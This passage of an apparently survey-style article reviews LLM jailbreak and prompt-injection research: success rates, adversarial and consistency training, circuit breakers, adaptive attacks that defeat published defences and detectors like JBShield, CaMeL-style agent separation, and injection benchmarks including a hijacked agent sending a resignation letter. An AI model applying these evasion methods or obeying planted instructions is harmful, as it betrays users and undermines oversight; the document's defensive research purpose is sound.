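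Attacks usually succeed more often when the attacker puts in more effort, but putting a request in an unfamiliar form can often work with little effort. Galisai and colleagues sent each restyled request only once and used no feedback, yet more than half of the answers were unsafe. The rate ranged from 36.83% for the least effective style to 64.68% for the most effective. For Anthropic's models the average was 16.73%, far above the 0.17% or less that Franco measured for fixed disguises. Refusal training may cover well-known encodings better than literary styles, though Galisai and colleagues' looser definition of success probably accounts for part of the gap.

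Safety filters affect any comparison between closed and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety filters. This matches what an attacker would face, but it compares complete products with models alone, so a gap in the scores does not show that the closed models themselves are more robust.

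### How long experts take

Some of these problems disappear if testers measure how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke every system they tested, but the time they needed varied widely. For some models, it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

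Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The gap between biology and other topics fits this explanation, since the same model can be well protected in one area and poorly protected in another.

At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000 bound. The two figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show that Fable 5 could be jailbroken for $1,400. They do illustrate that a skilled person who learns from each refusal could be much cheaper than a random search, though few people have that skill.

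### The newest models

The security firm Gray Swan has tested several models released since FAR.AI's study. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt, which may include several messages, gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
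| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still behind OpenAI's here, but the gap is far smaller than the one FAR.AI found between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google may have made real progress. The gap may also be smaller because this test measures the success rate of single attempts, not whether one prompt works on most requests.

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, succeeded at all. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

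An attack success rate counts a trivial jailbreak the same as a dangerous one. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. If developers adopt it, outsiders could at least distinguish a universal jailbreak for biology questions from a trick that produces a single rude poem.

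FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. Its *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers bypassed the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a tracker of how models behave as agents. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite their strong results, therefore protect the public only from harm that attackers could not do with less secure models.

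## Can robustness be trained into a language model?

FAR.AI tested complete products, so its results combine a model's own resistance with that of the filters around it. Researchers mostly study the effect of training alone on open-weight models with a few billion parameters, which they can retrain and attack without filters. On these models, several training methods have cut the success rate of published jailbreaks to a few percent. Adaptive attacks later reversed many of those gains, though one method tested in 2026 resisted them on some models.

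### Training on collected attacks

The simplest form of refusal training uses a fixed collection of harmful requests and known jailbreaks, each with a refusal as the correct answer. The loss for one example is

−log p(refusal | request)

which shrinks as the model gives the refusal a higher probability. Some versions add a second term that grows with the probability of a harmful answer, so that training pushes the model towards one text and away from another.

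*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the two-term version to Llama 3 8B, using undisguised harmful requests. It helped against most attacks, including prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. But the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. The model had probably learned to refuse requests that looked like its training examples, and PAIR's requests look like ordinary conversation.

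Collected examples also go out of date. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a developer changes its rules, training on old refusals still teaches the model the old rules. Training a newer model on an older model's answers can also make it less capable.

### Attacks generated during training

Image classifiers became robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks throughout training. This is much harder with text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and see whether that helps. The best-known gradient attack on language models, GCG, adds a string of tokens to a request and swaps them one at a time for others that make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a method that generates such strings throughout training and teaches the model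 to refuse despite them.

R2D2 worked well against GCG but much less well against some other attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with an ordinary refusal-trained version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests with R2D2 and 88.7% without it, but even with R2D2, PAIR succeeded on 59.9% and prefilling on 46.9%. The R2D2 model also scored 6.00 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model, though other differences in how the two models were made may explain some of that gap.

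An attacker can alter a model's internal numbers instead of its words. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which someone with the weights can shift slightly in any direction. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) applies Mądry and colleagues' min–max objective to these embeddings. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, but finding them is faster than searching for adversarial wording.

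Sheshadri and colleagues attacked deeper layers as well. If f is the part of the network before the attack and g the part after it, the attacker looks for a change δ, no longer than ε, that minimises

L( g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer )

and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to minimise

L( g(f(x) + δ), refusal )

They call this latent adversarial training. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so one internal change might stand for many different wordings. The table gives the success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the results of adding training against attacks on both the embeddings and the deeper layers.

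| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

On the older Llama 2, this took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much. Llama 3 lost little ability, with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their automated judge sometimes counted harmless answers as successful attacks, so the true success rates may be lower. But they could still jailbreak the model with prompts they wrote by hand.

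### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers, whatever the prompt. They argued that people can ask for a harmful answer in endless ways, but that the answers themselves are a smaller and better-defined target. Their method compares the activations h of the original model with those of the model in training:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_old(s), h_new(s))) + b × ‖h_old(r) − h_new(r)‖

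Here s is a harmful text and r an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activations for a harmful text were (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) would reduce the first term to zero, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text as before, and tends to produce nonsense or stop. The second term keeps the model's activations on ordinary text where they were. The weight a starts high and halves during training, while b grows from zero to the same final value.

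On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the conversation score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. One of the nine attacks, which changes the embeddings, succeeded on only 9.6% of requests. About a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to the embedding attack raised its success rate to 100%. Schwinn cautioned that this result might not carry over to attackers who can only type text, so circuit breakers could still have worked against ordinary jailbreaks.

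### Reasoning over written rules

With ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the developer's rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the rules directly to a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers:

1. Train the model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant rules in its system prompt, give it requests that test them, and collect chains of thought that cite the rules.
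3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it has to recall them.
4. Use reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a request in a simple cipher. The model decodes it, identifies the attempt to trick it, works out which rule applies and refuses. OpenAI reported that its first model of this kind, o1, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing a published set of jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that sound harmful. This was unusual because most methods improve one at the expense of the other.

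The chain of thought also gives attackers a new target. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly identified a request as harmful and then reasoned their way to answering it. In other studies, attackers exploited the safety reasoning a model displays, or led it through so much reasoning that it became less likely to refuse.

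### Consistency training

Many jailbreaks consist of a request that the model would refuse, with other text wrapped around it. Consistency training teaches the model to treat the wrapped request as it would the plain one. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions at Google DeepMind. The first works on outputs. The model answers the plain request, and that answer y becomes the target for the wrapped one:

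minimise −log p(y | wrapped request)

Nobody has to write refusals, and the targets always match the model's current rules and ability. The second version works on activations:

minimise the average of ‖h_new(wrapped) − h_old(plain)‖²

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts end with. These include the markers for the end of the user's turn, so the training acts on the model's state just before it starts to answer.

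On Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, the output version reduced the success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The activation version was much weaker but did less harm to ordinary use:

| Version | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

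These figures are averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two small sets of harmless requests, 191 in all, that other researchers wrote to provoke needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix most of the over-refusal. Their method also relies on the model handling the plain request well, because otherwise the training will make it consistently unsafe.

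### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nearly all the figures above come from attacks that existed before the defence did. In October 2025, Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-tested 12 existing defences. For each defence, they chose an attack method they thought likely to beat it.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate prompts, scores how well each does against the defended model, selects the most promising, and updates its way of producing new ones. The four kinds of attacker differ mainly in how they carry out the last step:

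- A gradient attacker uses the weights to estimate which tokens to change.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose own weights change as it earns rewards for successful prompts.
- A search attacker keeps a population of prompts and has a language model produce variations on the best ones.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them in an online contest, used their own judgement.

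Nasr and colleagues used only existing ideas, wanting to show that these were enough when adapted with care. They checked the successes by hand, because a strong attack can also fool the model that judges it.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
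| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed every time |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's own test procedure, and the procedures differ. Extra prompting means adding instructions that remind the model what to do or what to refuse. The types of attack that worked on an undefended model also worked against these defences. The filters are separate, smaller models that look for suspicious text. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter could hardly block them without also blocking real notes.

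Secret checks depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for instance, runs the model twice on the same document, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the document must have caused it. Even an attacker who knew nothing about this check got through 76% of the time, with planted text that happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design could try to write such text.

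The three rows on training matter most for robustness in the weights. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore planted instructions, and circuit breakers are the only trained defence against jailbreaks in the set. The 100% result settles the question Schwinn left open, because this time the attacker used text. But Nasr and colleagues did not test latent adversarial training, reasoning over rules or consistency training. They also note that image models did gain real robustness when researchers optimised attacks inside the training loop, at least against the kinds of attack used there. Their results are therefore strong evidence that a near-zero success rate on static attacks means little, but weaker evidence that training can't work.

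### What has survived adaptive attacks since

In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell tested consistency training the way Nasr and colleagues had recommended. They applied both versions to five open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker received its earlier attempts on a request, the model's replies and a score for each.

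The attacker succeeded on nearly 100% of harmful requests against the undefended models. Its success rate against the activation version fell to near zero on three of the five models. The output version did well against static attacks but failed much more often against the adaptive one. This reverses Irpan and colleagues' ranking, and a further experiment suggests why. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell took chains of thought that had led an undefended model to comply and inserted them into the defended models. The output version often followed the inserted reasoning to a harmful answer. The activation version tended to refuse anyway, probably because its refusal was already determined before the reasoning began.

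This is the best result so far for a defence in the weights, and the defence lowered MMLU scores by only a few points. But the attacker was a single, fairly small language model with no human help. The defence did worse against planted instructions, failing almost completely on one model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell found that most of the defence amounts to a shift in a single direction in the model's activations. When they subtracted enough of that direction from the defended Qwen3-8B, it complied with most jailbreaks again. Nobody has yet tried a gradient attack on the defence. An obvious first attempt would be to use the weights to search for text that has a similar effect to subtracting the direction.

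Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, used a search of this kind to break another defence. JBShield computes two scores from the model's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt if both are high. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG-style attacks in some settings. Derya and Sunar altered GCG to push the model's activations away from refusal while lowering the harmful-content score. The jailbreak score stayed high every time, but a low harmful-content score was enough to avoid a flag. On Llama 3 8B, their search produced candidates for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 47 of those 88 (53.4%) got a harmful answer without being flagged. After one recalibration of JBShield, the rate was 64.1%.

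They then built a replacement that leaves no single score to suppress. It measures how closely the activations line up with the model's refusal direction at three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with the usual pattern for harmless prompts and the usual pattern for openly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that fits neither. The distance from each pattern is

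d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

where f is the list of 15 numbers, μ their average for that kind of prompt, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. With only one number, this would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average were 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.05, a reading of 0.05 would have a distance of 3.

The new detector caught all 164 prompts made to beat JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked it with full knowledge of its design, and the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps. The attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the 15 numbers looking normal, and these aims usually conflict.

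The 7% figure is not the worst case, because the detector caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. JBShield had caught 77%. At its chosen threshold, the new detector also flags about 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, which would be far too many for a popular chatbot. So far, only its designers have attacked it, and only on one model.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) repeats the warning about static tests and also places its defence around the model instead of in its weights.

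### How much computing power should the attacker get?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large budget, though they accept that some real protection works by making attacks expensive. They distinguish attacks that no existing technology could carry out from attacks that require renting a cluster of chips for a day.

The new detector multiplies the work of an attack by 13, which is a small increase by the standards of cryptography. Each bit added to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, so four extra bits would multiply that work by 16. Modern keys usually have at least 128 bits.

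A company that sells a chatbot could reasonably object that its real attackers pay for their queries and can lose their accounts. It would also hide some information that the researchers gave their attackers, such as a filter's confidence score. For such a company, raising the time an expert needs from ten minutes to seven hours, as Davies reported for some models, is a real gain even if the expert always succeeds eventually. Success rates against an attacker with a large budget can't show such gains.

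Still, computing power was not the main reason the 12 defences failed. Contest participants had limited information about the systems, yet they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who claims a defence stops nearly all attacks has no good reason to exclude attackers like these. Giving attackers generous resources is a fair test of that claim, but a claim that a defence deters attackers needs a separate measurement of the resources an attack requires.

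### Simpler problems

Schwinn and colleagues had argued eight months earlier that the field was repeating the mistakes of research on image classifiers. They thought part of the trouble was that jailbreak tests measure both what a developer wants its model to refuse and how well the model refuses it under attack. One common benchmark, for example, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so a low score may reflect a different policy rather than a weak defence.

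Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler problems, including narrow behaviours that a short program can check, such as whether a model uses a slur when told to. An attack can also have a numerical goal, such as raising the probability of a particular sentence, which would let researchers track its progress step by step without another language model to judge the result. Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to work on open models that don't change between experiments, and to compare defences on shared public leaderboards. Much of this work could use small models, since nobody has made even a 7-billion-weight model robust.

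Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that few outsiders would re-test published defences for language models, because it takes too much work and computing power. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 such defences that same year, but this took researchers from three of the richest AI companies and a contest with hundreds of participants, so the prediction may well hold for everyone else.

One objection Schwinn and colleagues raise to their own argument is that models change so fast that solutions to small problems may soon be obsolete. Another is that language allows defences that images did not. A filter can detect harmful content in a chatbot's answer, whereas an image classifier's label, such as "cat", contains nothing to check.

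In the contest, people found attacks that the automated search had missed. This is a more serious difficulty for a leaderboard, which needs attacks that anyone can rerun, and in practice that means automated ones. Simple problems would help researchers build better attack algorithms and discard weak defences with little effort. Until those algorithms match skilled people, though, a defence could top the leaderboard and still fail against a person who spent an afternoon attacking it.

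## Can agents ignore instructions planted in what they read?

The best agents now ignore most planted instructions, but a persistent attacker can still get through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of automated prompt injection attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported the same month that a newly strengthened attacker had broken Claude Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. Developers can improve on this mainly by training the model to give planted instructions less weight, or by building the agent so that planted text cannot determine its actions.

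### One stream of text

Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant to find the time of Thursday's choir rehearsal in her inbox and email it to her friend Ben. A stranger has sent Maya an email containing a note that tells any AI assistant reading it to invite all her contacts to a pub quiz. The assistant works like this:

1. The software around the model puts together a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of tools and Maya's request.
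2. The model writes a command to search the inbox. The software runs the command and adds the emails it finds, including the stranger's, to the end of the prompt.
3. The model predicts what comes next. This should be a command to email Ben, but the stranger's note makes a command to email everyone more likely.
4. The software carries out whichever command the model writes. Both are valid, since Maya has allowed the assistant to send email.

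Maya may not notice if this goes wrong, because the assistant's final reply might mention only Ben, and few people read the long log of an agent's actions.

Most chat formats put special tokens around each message to show where it came from. But those markers are tokens in the same stream as the message, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argued that this makes the popular comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A website can stop SQL injection by sending the database its commands and its data separately, but a language model has no such separation.

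The attacker also doesn't need to pick a victim, since Anthropic's system card points out that the same email could go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Agents that browse the web are especially exposed. Anthropic notes that any page, advertisement or embedded document might carry an instruction, and that a hijacked agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

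### Training the model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine, including programs written by strangers. It proposes teaching the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any that arrive in an email, web page or tool result. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the developer asks for answers in French and the user asks for a short answer, the model can do both.

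OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on invented examples of conflicts between instructions with different levels of authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy from three levels to five, which raises the number of pairs of levels that can conflict from 3 to 10. It also weights the loss by the severity of a violation, since a web page that overrides the platform's safety rules does more damage than one that overrides a minor preference.

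StruQ (2024) uses reserved tokens to mark where instructions and data each begin. A filter deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot fake a boundary. The model then trains on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, trains on pairs of answers instead. For a prompt x that contains a planted instruction, y⁺ is an answer to the user's request and y⁻ is an answer to the planted one. The loss is

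−log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer during training, p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket rises to log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss falls. StruQ only rewards the good answer, whereas SecAlign also pushes the model away from the bad one.

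Adaptive attacks later beat StruQ and a newer version of SecAlign almost every time. One difficulty is that a model should sometimes follow instructions in the data. A programmer may want a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a downloaded file, and Maya may want her assistant to do what her boss asks in an email. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

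OpenAI now uses an attacker model to generate new injections and trains its browser agent against them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows it how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before committing to it. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users.

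### Keeping planted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a split between a planner model that never sees tool outputs and a quarantined model that reads them but makes no decisions.

In Maya's case, the planner would see only her request and the list of tools, and would write a short program:

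emails = search_inbox("choir rehearsal")
time = quarantined_model("When is Thursday's rehearsal?", emails)
send_email(to = "Ben", text = time)

The software runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the stranger's note but can only return a value for "time". The program has no line that emails all of Maya's contacts, and nothing in an email can add one.

CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a sandbox, which restricts what a whole program may do. A sandbox that allows email will also allow an email that leaks private data. A CaMeL rule might allow the assistant to send Maya's documents only to people she named herself, and require it to ask her about any address that came from an email.

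The design therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan and that data cannot flow where the rules forbid it. This holds even if the attacker knows the design and has unlimited attempts, as long as the software has no bugs and the rules are right. The guarantee about data flow is harder to establish. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python, such as its error handling, prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. It recommends a stricter language.

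Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. The loss would probably be larger for open-ended work, because the planner has to write the program before the material is read. It can't plan for a request like "do whatever my boss asks for in this email", since the actions depend on the email.

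David C recommends a simpler rule in the same spirit, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Maya's assistant would lose the power to send email as soon as it opened a stranger's message. That would stop the quiz invitations, but it would also stop the message to Ben.

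### Does separation count as robustness by default?

CaMeL can make a product robust by default, but not the model inside it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the design treats the model as a black box, and the same model in an ordinary agent would be as easy to hijack as before. The protection also depends on someone writing good rules for each tool, which may be easy for an email assistant but hard for an agent that can run any program.

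Separation also fails to stop some attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes injections that give an agent a different task from those that feed it false information while it does the right one. If the stranger's email gives the wrong time for the rehearsal, CaMeL will send that wrong time to Ben. David C gives a harder case, in which a candidate hides text in a CV telling a recruitment system's model to approve it for interview. The system exists to produce the model's judgement of the CV, so keeping that judgement away from the tools does not help. Any system that uses a model to assess untrusted text still needs a model that is hard to fool.

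### Contests and benchmarks

The largest public test of 2025 was a contest on Gray Swan's platform, in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. In one, a user persuaded a medical assistant to look up and reveal another patient's records. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks, and nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. These figures include attacks by both users and third parties, so they do not measure planted instructions alone.

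Gray Swan has since built a benchmark that tests only planted instructions. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked on many models. An attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

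Such figures depend heavily on the attacks in the benchmark. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, less than half the later figure. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began testing with filters that pass some requests to an older model. All these attacks are also static, so Anthropic runs other tests with attackers that it or Gray Swan has tuned to the scenarios. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the last column look for planted instructions in what the model reads, and in the browser test they also block dangerous actions.

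| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The graphical-interface result is a large improvement on the 17.8% per attempt that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 in February. The coding results are much worse, but they mostly reflect the older Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's cybersecurity filter sent about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a filter meant to stop misuse by users had made the product easier for third parties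 to hijack.

The same excuse does not apply to Opus 5, because some of the attacks succeeded against the model itself. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5, although no attack had worked in the browser test that led The Decoder to suggest the problem might be solved in browsers. Resistance to injections has not improved steadily from model to model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers found Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking injections. The researchers accused Anthropic of disclosing this quietly under a reassuring headline, and found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

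Anthropic calls the threat model in its coding test highly permissive, because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact scenario and might be caught after repeated failures. This is a fair point about an attack on one company's coding agent, but it is less reassuring about mass email, where the attacker can try once on each of many people. If an injection works 0.1% of the time, sending it to 10,000 inboxes would compromise about ten of them.

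OpenAI's figures come from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while users who tried to override higher-ranked instructions directly succeeded about 0.05% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates fell to 0.21% and 0.01%. That is an 18-fold improvement against planted instructions, but OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may do better against this attacker than against an unfamiliar one.

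### Can the problem be solved completely?

The NCSC and OpenAI both doubt that agents can always ignore planted instructions. The NCSC's David C argues that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully mitigated. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted helper that an outsider can always trick into misusing its authority. In the same month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams that target people. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting, and aims to make their attacks more difficult and expensive.

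The NCSC's argument shows that a model's architecture offers no guarantee against planted instructions. It does not show how low the failure rate can go, since a model may learn to distinguish instructions from data even if nobody built that distinction into it. The results for Astra and Fable 5.1 suggest that models are learning to do this fairly well. Those results do not refute either position, because a 0.21% failure rate against one attacker is still far from the protection a database gets from separating commands and data.

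The two organisations differ more in what they recommend. OpenAI puts most of its effort into finding attacks and training against them, and advises users to give agents narrow tasks, limit access to logged-in accounts and check before approving a purchase or an email. David C wants developers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what it can then do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He cites CaMeL as an early example. He also advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal that someone is still refining an attack, and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

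## Do larger and more capable models become robust on their own?

Newer models often resist attacks better than their predecessors, but the evidence so far suggests that greater capability only makes a model easier to defend, and developers still have to build the defenses. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on FAR.AI's research, Gleave (2024) explained that it is reasonable to hope scaling will make models robust, because some problems that resisted solution for more than a decade were then solved mostly with more computing power and data. Gleave also asked whether the first models capable of large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks.

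### A superhuman Go program

The board game Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The best programs play far better than any human, they train by competing, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Before each move, KataGo examines many possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning.

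Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the weights. Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players.

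The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. But it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

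This weakness probably survived because KataGo learned by playing against itself. Self-play penalizes a mistake only if the opponent can exploit it, and a copy of KataGo has the same weakness. KataGo could therefore become superhuman against ordinary play without learning to judge these rings.

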